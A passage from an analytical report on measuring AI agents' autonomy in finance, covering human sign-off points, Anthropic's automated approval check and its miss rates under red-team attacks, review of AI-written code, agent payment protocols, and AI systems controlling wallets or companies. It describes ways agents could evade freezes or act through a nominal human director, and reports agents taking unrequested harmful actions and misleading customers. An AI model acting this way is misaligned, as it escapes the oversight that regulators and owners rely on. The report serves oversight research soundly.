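Some of the work agents do is also publicly visible. Anthropic's Claude Code makes 2.6 million public commits (saved changes to code) a week on GitHub, or 4.5% of all public commits, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That implies about 58 million public commits a week from all sources. GitHub was processing 275 million commits a week in total, so if the figures cover the same period, nearly four-fifths were private and outsiders could not see them. These probably include most companies' internal code.

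If an ordinary firm rents its AI over the internet, outsiders could learn little from its chips or electricity use. The lender's agents might run in a data centre hundreds of miles away, alongside those of thousands of other firms. The AI supplier has the best outside record, a daily count of the tokens the lender's agents used. The lender cannot edit that record, and a regulator could use a sudden tenfold rise to decide when to visit. A journalist or small creditor would have no right to see the record.

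## Do people still approve what AI agents do, and does their approval count?

A regulator could learn from an AI supplier's token count that the lender's agents had become ten times busier, but not whether anyone at the lender still approved what they did. A sign-off point is a step where an action cannot proceed until a person approves it, as when a loan cannot go out until an officer agrees. Outsiders can measure how many sign-off points remain, how often people refuse at them, and how much people examine before they decide. These measures can change separately, since the lender could keep every sign-off point while its one remaining officer approved each loan in two seconds.

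### Listing the sign-off points

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), a body of national securities regulators, published a toolkit in May 2026 for supervising how financial firms use AI, including AI agents. Supervisors who follow it consider whether a person would notice and fix a failure before it harmed anyone. According to Mondaq, they can also sort AI systems into four levels of human involvement. The table applies these levels to loan payments at the lender.

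| Level | How the AI system acts | A loan payment at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-control | It cannot act alone, and a person uses or ignores its output | An officer reads the agent's assessment, then decides and pays the loan herself |
| Human-in-the-loop | It acts only if a person approves | The agent prepares the payment, which goes out when the officer approves it |
| Human-on-the-loop | It acts unless a person disapproves | The agent pays after an hour unless the officer stops it |
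| Human-out-of-the-loop | It acts without a person | The agent pays at once |

Only human-in-control and human-in-the-loop arrangements require a person to sign off. When the loan officer moves from in the loop to on the loop, her inattention lets a bad loan through, where before it would have delayed a good one.

The permission lists that Chan and colleagues propose could serve as an inventory of sign-off points. A company has to decide which actions need approval before it can deploy agents, so most of the work is collecting those decisions from different teams and keeping the list up to date. An invented list for the lender, using IOSCO's levels, might look like this.

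| Action | Level last year | Level this year | Times a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a refusal letter | In the loop | Out of the loop | 3,000 |
| Pay out a loan under $10,000 | In the loop | Out of the loop | 2,000 |
| Pay out a larger loan | In the loop | In the loop | 100 |
| Change the pricing rule | In control | In the loop | 2 |
| Delete old loan records | In the loop | On the loop | 1 |

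The lender has cut its sign-off points from five to two, a drop of 60%. But the number of actions that wait for a person has fallen by 98%, from 5,103 a month to 102, because the lender automated the two most frequent types. An examiner would have to read the list of sign-off points to notice the deletion of records, because it happens only once a month and neither figure highlights it.

She would also have to find out whether staff follow it, since Chan and colleagues warn that approval may be perfunctory. They add that more reliable agents may need fewer sign-offs, so a shorter list is not always worse. IOSCO is similarly worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment. Its toolkit covers whether the person overseeing an AI system knows enough to do so, and whether anyone holds that person accountable.

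Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report Supervisory Toolkit for AI use in Capital Markets* (2026) notes that the toolkit is non-binding, so it does not require firms to keep such a list. It does include metrics that regulators can use to track how firms adopt AI, according to Investment Executive's *IOSCO takes on growing AI risk*. IOSCO will next review how firms handle governance, disclosure and record-keeping for AI. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026) invited firms and others to contribute by June 26.

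### How often people approve, refuse and interrupt

This report has no comparable figures from lenders, but Anthropic has published detailed ones for its coding agent, Claude Code. Until August 2026, the default settings required users to approve each action. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions. People with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

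Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from the moment Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic's explanation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but people often interrupt for reasons other than oversight. Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the largest group, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the tool enough to keep using it, so the comparison does not show that experience makes any one person more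 trusting.

An interruption can also come too late, because the agent may already have acted. The typical turn lasted only about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses a software vendor's own data, classifies more than 80% of long-running turns as low supervision, though another vendor might define that category differently.

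The February study also covers agents that other companies build on Claude. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. This is a much looser standard than a sign-off point, since the person might only have been chatting with the agent. But the figure could be too low, because a customer may have staff who review the agent's work later, out of Anthropic's view. Claude made these classifications too, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from checking the underlying data by hand.

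People were less involved in more complex work. They had some part in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. In the sample, 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. A regulator would most want to know how many of those had a person's approval. We can't tell from the overall 73% of calls with human involvement, because the other 27% could include all of the irreversible actions or none.

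Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off, so the prompts covered fewer actions than one might expect.

An approval rate of 97% does not prove that people were careless. If 97% of the commands were safe and useful, a careful reader would approve 97% of them, the same rate as someone who refused 3% at random without reading any. A rejected plan is also ambiguous, since the user may simply have preferred another design. Still, the contrast suggests that people think harder about a few large questions than about hundreds of small ones. A firm that replaced 500 routine prompts with five plans to approve might be better supervised, even though it would record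 99% fewer approvals.

### A test with dangerous commands

To find out whether users who approve nearly everything read what they approve, someone has to show them an action they should refuse. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research vendor, to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated check.

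The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using the testers and the automated check together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only six more than the check alone. The testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the check missed if the two had made mistakes independently. Those commands were apparently hard for people to catch too, which is a reason not to assume that a person and an automated system will catch each other's mistakes.

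The testers also refused dangerous commands less often as a session went on, from about 17% of those that appeared early to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The check's refusal rate did not change. A loan officer who approves payments all day may tire in the same way, though this study cannot show this.

Anthropic was testing its own product against the alternative and had a commercial reason to prefer the result it got. By its own count, its business customers who use automatic approval complete about 25% more code changes. The testers had less to lose than most developers because they were not protecting their own code. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated output more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. The comparison covered only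 dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Readers also need to know what share of safe commands a check blocks.

The company's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic approval. These percentages don't account for how often each kind of session gets flagged. If the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones, such actions would occur in 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 72 of every 100,000 automatic ones, reversing the ranking.

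Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the automated check with synthetic attacks and sent Anthropic those that succeeded. After Anthropic strengthened the check, Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across the seen and unseen attacks together, the share the check missed fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so the 7% figure does not estimate how much the check misses in ordinary work.

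Anthropic made automatic approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from August 14. In October, it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. According to Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, OpenAI's coding agent has a similar option, which passes final approval to a separate reviewer agent.

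Ordinary firms have begun to follow. Garner Health, a health care company, made automatic approval the default for all 550 employees. At Adobe, agents update price and promotion pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers review the finished changes. Adobe has therefore kept human approval but moved it to the end of the work, which is reasonable if nothing irreversible happens earlier.

### How closely people read what they approve

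Approval of a finished change is a safeguard only if the reviewer reads the change. Outsiders can rarely measure this, but they can in open-source software, where reviews are public. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 code repositories from 224 organizations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents left any trace in these projects, with the nine months to June 2026. By the end, at least 17% of proposed changes showed signs of AI, and the median regular contributor was submitting 183% more code than in early 2024.

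In June 2026, people were still reviewing most merged changes. Someone other than the author had reviewed 78.8% of changes with no detected AI, about the same as in early 2024, and 71.2% of changes with detected AI. This gap almost disappears, to 78.2% and 78.1%, when projects are weighted by their number of core contributors instead of their number of changes.

In a hypothetical example, a large project with 90 contributors reviews 80% of its changes, whether or not AI helped write them, while a small project with 10 contributors reviews 50%.

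| | Contributors | Share reviewed | Changes without AI | Changes with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large project | 90 | 80% | 800 | 100 |
| Small project | 10 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| Reviewed, counting every change equally | | | 77% | 65% |
| Reviewed, weighting projects by contributors | | | 77% | 77% |

The gap of 12 points appears only because AI-written changes are more common in the project that reviews less. Neither project treats AI-written code more leniently, so the real data do not show that reviewers relax when AI wrote the code. Still, a larger share of AI-written code than of other code goes in unreviewed, which is what matters to someone who has to rely on it.

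Unreviewed work can also increase sharply while the review rate stays steady. Someone other than the author reviewed 71.4% of merged AI-assisted changes in October 2025 and 71.2% in June 2026, but the number merged without such a review rose from about 250 a month to about 2,800. Part of that increase may come from projects that began to label their use of AI.

Review rates were much lower for 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026, while the accounts' share of all merged changes grew from 4.7% to 15.2%. In projects that were active throughout the study, the June 2026 review rate was higher, at 44%. Bodkin and colleagues chose these accounts by volume alone and did not examine their changes, some of which may be routine updates that need little review.

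Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for others. Bodkin and colleagues think this suggests reviewers were paying less attention. However, comments per change, calculated from their monthly figures, fell much less.

| Reviewed changes | Early 2024 | June 2026, AI detected | June 2026, no AI detected |
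|---|---|---|---|
| Lines per change | 366 | 772 | 603 |
| Comments per change | 1.45 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.44 | 1.82 |

Reviewers were leaving about a quarter fewer comments on each change, but the changes had grown by 65% or more. People seem to have been giving slightly less attention to much bigger changes, rather than to have stopped paying attention. Whether that is dangerous depends on what the extra lines contain. The line count includes files that software generates automatically, which may need few comments. The comment count excludes comments by AI reviewers, which may have found some of the errors that people used to point out.

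The "no AI detected" group probably also includes a good deal of AI-written code, since some tools leave no trace. That might explain why comments on both groups fell. Companies' private code could be quite different, and the evidence about it is mostly anecdotal. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

Comments are a rough proxy for reading, since a reviewer can study a change for an hour and find nothing to say. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that companies also search their records of people's work with agents for signs of how long people inspected the output and whether they questioned it. At the lender, an examiner could look at how long each loan file was open before the officer approved it. A median of four seconds would strongly suggest that the officer wasn't reading the files, but four minutes would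 be only mildly reassuring, because she may have left them open while doing something else.

### Better protection, or nobody to question?

The case for removing sign-offs is stronger than many people would expect, because requiring a person to approve every step could make a firm less safe. Staff would probably approve almost everything anyway. If the figures from Anthropic's test held elsewhere, a person clicking through prompts would let through 864 of every 1,000 dangerous actions, while the automated check would let through 110. The check also does not get tired, and an outsider can test it on the same actions every month.

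Besides catching an agent's mistakes, a sign-off puts a person in a position to refuse an unlawful order and gives outsiders someone to question later. The test did not measure either of these uses. Anthropic's check looks for destructive or irreversible actions, actions directed outside the user's systems, and actions that do not match what the user wanted. The company's study of real sessions likewise counted only harm the user had not explicitly requested.

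In the earlier example, a chief executive tells her agents to inflate the incomes on loan applications. The agents would be doing what she asked, inside her own systems, and might destroy nothing. A check designed to protect her from her agents probably wouldn't stop them, although the model behind the agents might refuse. A high score on dangerous commands is therefore very weak evidence that outsiders control management.

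Some automated rules do bind the user. For example, Claude Code's check should never approve sending a company's secrets to an outside destination. Firms can also add their own prohibitions, so a lender could bar its agents from deleting loan records. But the lender's managers would decide whether to adopt that rule, and an outsider would need to know if they later removed it.

A human sign-off may not help outsiders understand a decision, because the person approving it may know nothing useful about it. If a loan officer approved 400 loans without reading them, an examiner can question her, but she cannot explain why any particular applicant got a loan. She may still get the blame. Bodkin and colleagues discuss this danger using the term "moral crumple zone", which means a person who answers for a system that she can neither understand nor control.

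People may also become worse at judging what they approve. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. If loan officers lose their skills in the same way, requiring their sign-off again after a few years would not bring back the protection it once gave.

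An examiner may still be able to question an automated approver. She could give it the same loan twice, changing only the applicant's address, to see whether the decision changes. She couldn't run that test on a loan officer, who would remember the first file. But she would need the version of the approver that made the original decision, along with the instructions and records it had at the time. If the supplier has replaced that version and kept no copy, she can't test it.

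The same company may provide both the agent and the system that approves its actions, so one flawed update could weaken approval at thousands of firms on the same day. Mondaq lists dependence on a few AI providers among the risks that IOSCO wants supervisors to watch.

### Measurements that would separate the two readings

A regulator that sees sign-offs disappearing should therefore find out whether the replacement catches more mistakes and whether anyone can still refuse or explain. The most direct way is to have an outsider repeat Anthropic's experiment with more varied test cases. At the lender, these could include mistakes by agents, unlawful instructions from management, and ordinary loans to reveal false alarms, all using fictitious applicants.

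False alarms determine how useful the remaining human review can be. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which ten are dangerous, and the check catches 89% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It would block about nine dangerous actions and 100 safe ones. If people then reviewed only the blocked actions, they would read 109 instead of 10,000, and one in 12 would be dangerous instead of one in 1,000. But they would have no chance of seeing the one dangerous action that the check allowed unless they also reviewed a random sample of the rest. The people at Anthropic who read about 50 escalated cases a week likewise don't see dangerous actions that were never escalated.

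Refusals at the remaining sign-off points would show whether people use the time they have gained to review cases carefully. If the lender cuts its monthly sign-offs from 1,000 to 50 and refusals fall from 30 to 15, the refusal rate rises from 3% to 30%. That would fit a firm that now asks people only about difficult cases, and whose reviewers consider each one. If refusals fall to one or two, either the agents have become very good or people are still approving by habit, and the planted cases would show which.

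Firms could also compare how often AI-generated work turns out to be faulty after different kinds of review, which Chan and colleagues propose as their ninth metric. A company would record whether a person reviewed each piece of work, how much AI helped with the review, what defects emerged, how serious they were and when someone found them. Chan and colleagues expect this metric to take more effort than any of their other measures of oversight, partly because people disagree about what counts as a defect.

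Simply comparing how often loans go wrong after each kind of review could be badly misleading. If people review the 100 riskiest loans and eight go wrong, while the automated check handles 900 routine ones and 18 go wrong, the failure rates are 8% and 2%. The people may still be the better reviewers, since they had the harder loans. The lender could correct for this by randomly assigning some loans of the same type to each kind of review. The results would take months, so this measurement lags the others.

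Finally, an examiner could randomly choose 100 of last month's approvals and try to find out why each one happened. For a person's approval, she would ask the named approver to explain it without help from AI. Bodkin and colleagues would go further and require such explanations for the work to continue. For an automated approval, the examiner would ask for the record and try to reproduce the decision. The table shows how the results might differ.

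| Measurement | If the change improves protection | If it moves decisions out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Planted mistakes by agents | The firm catches more than before | The firm may also catch more than before |
| Planted unlawful orders from management | A person or the system refuses as often as staff used to | Nobody refuses |
| Refusals at the remaining sign-off points | The rate rises, because people now see the hard cases | The rate stays near zero, and people also miss planted cases |
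| Last month's approvals | An examiner can get an explanation or reproduce the decision | She finds only the word "approved" |

Mistakes by agents are the easiest of these to test, and firms have the most reason to test them because the mistakes cost them money. But these tests cannot distinguish the two readings, because the result may be good under either one. If the lender's new system caught 89 of 100 planted mistakes but carried out all 20 planted orders to break the law, the lender would be better protected against its agents' mistakes, but its borrowers would be at greater risk of illegal treatment by the lender.

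## When do AI agents hold accounts, money or legal standing?

The lender's agents pay out small loans without anyone's approval, but the money still belongs to the lender and is held at a bank that can stop the payments. Agents can also come closer to having their own money. An agent may spend from someone else's account within a limit, have its own payment card or other credentials, be the only party able to move the money in a digital wallet, or run a legal entity that has no active human manager. The table applies these four arrangements to the lender.

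| Arrangement | At the lender | Who is liable | Who can freeze the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends from an account within a limit | The agent buys credit reports from the lender's account, up to $200 a day | The lender, or its bank if the payment counts as unauthorized | The lender, its bank or a court |
| Has its own card or credentials | The agent pays with a separate card linked to that account | The lender, subject to the card scheme's dispute rules | The same parties, and the card issuer can cancel that card alone |
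| Alone controls a wallet | Only the agent has the key to a wallet of digital tokens | In principle whoever deployed the agent, if anyone can find them | Possibly only the company that issues the tokens |
| Runs a legal entity | A company owns the loans and the agent makes all its decisions | The company, up to what it owns, and perhaps a director who neglected her duties | The company's bank or a court, and the state can dissolve the company |

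Giving an agent its own card can make the agent easier to control, because an auditor can see exactly what it spent. Outsiders lose much more control when only the agent can use a wallet. Whoever has a wallet's secret key can move the money in it. A court can order the lender to hand over the balance, but the lender cannot comply if nobody there has the key.

The company that issues an agent's tokens may still be able to freeze them. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs, looked at x402, a widely used payment protocol for agents. It found that 99.6% of the money sent through x402 was in USDC, a stablecoin (a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar). Circle, which issues USDC, can block any address from sending or receiving it, and did so to sanctioned addresses in 2022. Circle could therefore freeze almost all of this money if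 someone told it which addresses to block. But an agent that expected a freeze could first exchange its USDC for a token that has no issuer.

### Who pays for a bad purchase?

Liability is already uncertain when an agent spends from an ordinary bank account. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) explains that a person used to confirm each payment, whereas an agent interprets a standing set of objectives. Suppose the lender tells an agent to pay every invoice that matches an approved purchase order, and it pays a matching invoice for computers that never arrived. The bank could say the lender authorized the payment, while the lender could say it never authorized this one. Whether a payment counts as authorized can greatly affect how much the customer loses. A British consumer, for example, usually loses at most £35 from an unauthorized payment.

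British rules on authentication are hard to apply to agents for the same reason. According to Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation*, the payer must prove her identity in two independent ways and know the amount and payee. A customer who authorizes an agent in January cannot know what it will buy in March. She might comply by authenticating once, when she sets up the agent, or by listing merchants she trusts, but only if the arrangement satisfies the rules in substance.

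When a payment involving several AI agents goes wrong, it may be unclear whose mistake it was. UK Finance (2025), the trade body for British banks, warns that a flaw in one agent can spread errors through others and make the source hard to identify. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* says that card disputes usually concern one clear order, but there is no settled way to reverse a payment that went wrong in a chain of agents paying other agents.

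### How an agent pays

Companies released several payment protocols for agents in 2025 and 2026. They differ in how much they tell outsiders about who authorized a payment.

Google announced AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, according to Splunk's *The Agent Economy*. Under AP2, the user either signs the exact basket of goods or signs conditions, such as a price limit, and lets the agent buy later. ACP, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, lets a user complete a purchase inside a conversation with an AI assistant. Card schemes have adapted their systems. Visa (2026) announced a directory of agents and merchants it has verified, and says it is adding more data to the tokens that stand in for card numbers.

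x402 works without a card or a bank account. Suppose an agent at the lender asks a data company's server for a credit report. The server replies with a price, say five cents, and the agent signs a payment with its wallet's key. A go-between called a facilitator checks the signature, submits the payment to a blockchain (a public ledger) and pays the network fee. The server then sends the report. As Hodge points out, no person reviews the payment between signature and settlement, so there is nowhere to put a hold or a confirmation step.

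| Protocol | Who authorizes the payment | What is on record | What the payee sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The user, for each basket or by conditions set in advance | A signed statement of what the user allowed | Proof that a user authorized the purchase |
| ACP | The user, in the conversation | The merchant's order and the payment company's file | An order with a payment token |
| Visa's system for agents | The cardholder, who lets the agent use a token for her card | The card payment, with added data | A card payment from an agent that it can look up in Visa's directory |
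| x402 | Whoever has the wallet's key | Two addresses, an amount and a time, all public | A wallet address |

Anyone can read the x402 record, but it doesn't show whether an AI agent, a simple script or a person made the payment. An investigator could learn much more from AP2's record, though only by getting it from the companies involved.

Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo also offer the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which can settle payments on a blockchain or in ordinary currency. GoCardless' *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026) describes what the payment company calls Britain's first live bank-to-bank payment through an agent, a donation to the food bank charity Trussell in September. The donor still confirmed the payment herself. By contrast, the law firm Freshfields (2026) describes prefunded wallets from which an agent can spend up to a cap without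 asking.

### How much money do agents move?

Payments made with x402 are easy to count because they are recorded on public blockchains, but the totals vary greatly. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counts every payment on five blockchains in August 2026 that used the same kind of signature as x402. About 88% of the money went through a single contract that moves USDC between blockchains, which is unrelated to agents buying things. On Polygon, one of the five, a trading venue received 64% of the money.

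*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136.7 million payments, worth $44.1 million, that known x402 facilitators submitted on the blockchain Base between September 2025 and June 2026. In 21% of the payments, the money returned to the same wallet or circulated within a closed group of wallets. Another 64% were between linked wallets, which might belong to an operator inflating its numbers or to a platform that manages wallets for its customers. Only 15% went to anyone outside a known group.

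Ling and colleagues conclude that independent demand was worth between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The lower figure is the amount that demonstrably reached a listed service, and the upper figure is what remains after removing payments they can prove were artificial. They also estimate that someone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for about $356,000 in network fees. Facilitators pay those fees, so an operator can inflate the payment count at almost no cost to itself.

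Hodge estimated how much of the money paid through x402 on three blockchains came from AI agents. Of $52.7 million in payments, $25.6 million remained after Hodge removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. Hodge attributed 0.6% of that remainder ($154,000) to agents under a strict test and 7.5% ($1.9 million) under a loose one. Both tests assume that an agent pays varying prices, so they would miss an agent that keeps buying the same thing.

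| Count | Coverage | Before screening | After screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitquery | Five blockchains, August 2026 | $2.59 billion | $317 million without the transfer contract |
| Hodge | Three blockchains, from May 2025 | $52.7 million | $0.15 million to $1.9 million that looks like agents |
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | $44.1 million | $0.19 million to $20.3 million of independent demand |
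| Visa | x402, May 2025 to April 2026 | More than $15.0 million | $15.0 million without identified tests and self-dealing |

Even the screened figures appear inconsistent. Visa says the average payment is a fraction of a cent, but its own totals of $15.0 million and 109.6 million payments give an average of about 14 cents. Bitquery says agents moved a combined total of about $57,000 on Base and Polygon in August, but 5.7 million one-cent payments on Polygon account for that entire sum. On Base, a single wallet also paid one seller 13.2 million times in 52 days at about 0.7 cents each, or roughly $92,000 in total.

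The choice of measure can also reverse the apparent trend. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reports that monthly x402 volume fell from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026. Bitquery's much broader total jumped that spring because the transfer contract started up in May. A regulator relying on the broader total would have wrongly concluded that agent spending was booming.

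Cards could eventually matter more, because people use them for larger purchases, but few figures on agents' card payments are public. In late 2025, Visa (2025) reported "hundreds" of controlled transactions by agents and predicted that millions of consumers would use agents to complete purchases by the 2026 holiday season. Financial firms seem to use agents mainly to advise people. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cites a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator, which found that 80% of 105 firms had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out.

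### What agents have done with money

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 AI models by giving them small budgets of real USDC and 80 purchasing tasks with simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. Three models made no payment or budget errors. When a seller asked for a second payment for data an agent had already bought, the agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine times, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same developer, paid all nine times.

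A spending limit would not have caught these mistakes. In one task with a budget of 2.4 cents, Sonnet paid twice for the same filing and spent 1.3 cents. Opus refused to pay twice, bought the filing from a more expensive seller and spent 2.2 cents. Someone comparing only the totals would have preferred Sonnet, even though it was cheated. Chen and colleagues work for BlockRun, which runs the gateway that connected the agents to the models. Each model attempted each task only once, so the ranking of the models is less certain than the general weakness.

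In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with suppliers, while people did the physical work. Claude sold some items below cost, for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and reduced the shop's net worth from about $1,000 to under $800.

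Newer models did better in a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, and the shop had few loss-making weeks. But Claude was ready to commit to buying onions months ahead at a fixed price until an employee mentioned that American law has banned onion futures since 1958. It also offered someone a security guard job at $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage. Today's models might avoid both mistakes, but the shop relied on an employee who knew the law to catch the onion one, and a business with no staff might not have such a person. Anthropic and Andon Labs also remained legally responsible throughout, so the trial did not test what happens when no one is legally responsible for the business.

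### Could an AI system control a company?

No major legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, so an agent cannot own property or be sued, but a company can. Starting in 2014, the American law professor Shawn Bayern argued that an AI system could act through a company. A founder would set up a limited liability company with herself as its only owner, or "member". She would write into its operating agreement that the company will do whatever the AI system decides, give the company some money, and resign. If the company survives without a member, the AI system effectively has the company's power to own property, sign contracts and sue.

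One objection is that many American states follow a model law that dissolves such a company after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern answers that two companies could own each other, so that each always has a member. Critics such as the lawyer Matthew Scherer reply that these statutes assume that a company has people, and that courts would not read them as allowing one without any. No court appears to have decided the question.

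There are also practical obstacles, since somebody has to file tax returns, pay state fees and satisfy a bank. An agent could probably hire a filing service for the first two, but satisfying a bank is harder because it will normally insist on identifying a human.

The simpler way to leave an AI system in effective control is to keep a person nominally in charge. The British Companies Act 2006 requires every company to have at least one human director, and a director who approves everything an agent proposes satisfies that requirement. She would be breaching her duty to exercise independent judgment, but someone has to discover the breach and take her to court. Delaware requires human directors for corporations but not human managers for limited liability companies.

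British law imposes duties on a "shadow director", a person whose directions a company's board usually follows. An AI system is not a person, so it cannot be a shadow director, though someone who secretly configures it might be.

Beneficial-ownership rules, which require companies to disclose the people who ultimately own or control them, have a similar weakness:

- In Britain, a company must report anyone who has more than 25% of its shares or votes, or who otherwise has significant influence or control over it. Since November 2025, the companies register has been phasing in identity checks for these people and for directors.
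- In the European Union, a company that cannot identify a beneficial owner must name a senior manager instead.
- In the United States, the Treasury exempted American companies from federal ownership reporting in March 2025. Separate rules require banks to ask many corporate customers for their main owners and for one individual who has significant responsibility for running the company.

All these rules depend on identifying a human being, so a company run by an agent has an incentive to name one. An identity check proves that the person exists, but not that they make any of the company's decisions.

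### What the FCA expects

The FCA published guidance on AI agents on November 24, 2026. According to The Paypers, it asks firms to consider whether they should accept payments that an agent instructs or that come from a digital wallet an agent controls, and what liabilities they would take on. Firms should also work out how to establish that they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong.

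A financial firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance even if another company supplied the AI system. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* reports that they must be able to show that they understand how autonomous their systems are and can control the risks in real time. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can fine firms, ban individuals from regulated work and prosecute. Technology companies may need authorization too. CNA's *AI financial services trigger regulation warning from UK watchdog* notes that the FCA's guidance came out on the day Meta launched its personal agent Muse in Britain. Muse can renew car insurance and make purchases.

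This gives outsiders someone to punish when a regulated firm accepts or makes a bad payment. It has less effect on a wallet that pays another wallet without using a regulated firm. The guidance also lets each firm decide whether to accept agents' payments, so an agent that one bank refuses may find another that accepts it.

The law is still unsettled. In *Modernising payment services regulation*, a consultation that closed on October 6, the UK government asked whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability need updating for agents. The government also plans a "trust framework" covering liability and ways to identify agents, according to GoCardless' *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* (2026). In the United States, the brokerage regulator FINRA warned in January that agents may exceed their users' authority. Sheppard Mullin, in *FINRA Highlights Supervisory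 Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI* (2026), takes this to mean that firms remain responsible for supervising what their agents do.

### Four usable indicators

An examiner could follow four measurements, each with a different source of data.

| Indicator | Who has the data | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Payments that no person approved | The firm, its bank and its payment companies | Which payments an agent started, unless the protocol labels them |
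| Total of all agents' spending limits | The firm and its card issuers | Limits in software that only the firm can see |
| Balances in agent-controlled wallets | Anyone can read the balances, and wallet platforms know their customers | Whether an agent controls the wallet, and whether a person has a copy of the key |
| Entities with no identifiable human controller | Company registers and banks | Whether the named person decides anything |

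To count payments made without approval, the examiner could compare the bank's list of payments with the firm's approval log. If the bank lists 2,400 payments in a month and the log has 300 approvals, each for a single payment, at least 2,100 payments were made without approval. The firm could add false approvals to its log, but it could not remove payments from the bank's list.

A firm can truthfully report the spending limit for each agent and still understate what its agents can spend together. If the lender gives each of its 60 agents a limit of $500 a day, together they may spend $30,000 a day, or $900,000 in a 30-day month. The total is a leading indicator because a firm usually has to raise its limits before its agents can spend more. Limits on single payments are less useful. Hodge observes that agents' payments are too small to reach nearly any threshold based on value, even though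 there are enough of them that they would exceed nearly every threshold based on count.

Wallet balances are harder to inflate than payment volumes. An operator that sends the same $1,000 between its own wallets 1,000 times creates $1 million in volume, but the wallets still contain only $1,000. A balance also shows how long an agent could keep running without new income. An agent that has $90,000 in its wallet and spends $3,000 a month on computing can run for 30 months, and a creditor could not stop it during that time by refusing to lend.

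AI agents' wallets are hard to find. Owners can declare their agents in public registries, but Hodge reports that most don't, and those with something to hide are presumably the least likely to. Wallet platforms and Circle could give a regulator better information, because some of their customers have to identify themselves. A person may also keep a spare key to an agent's wallet, which would make the agent look more independent than it is.

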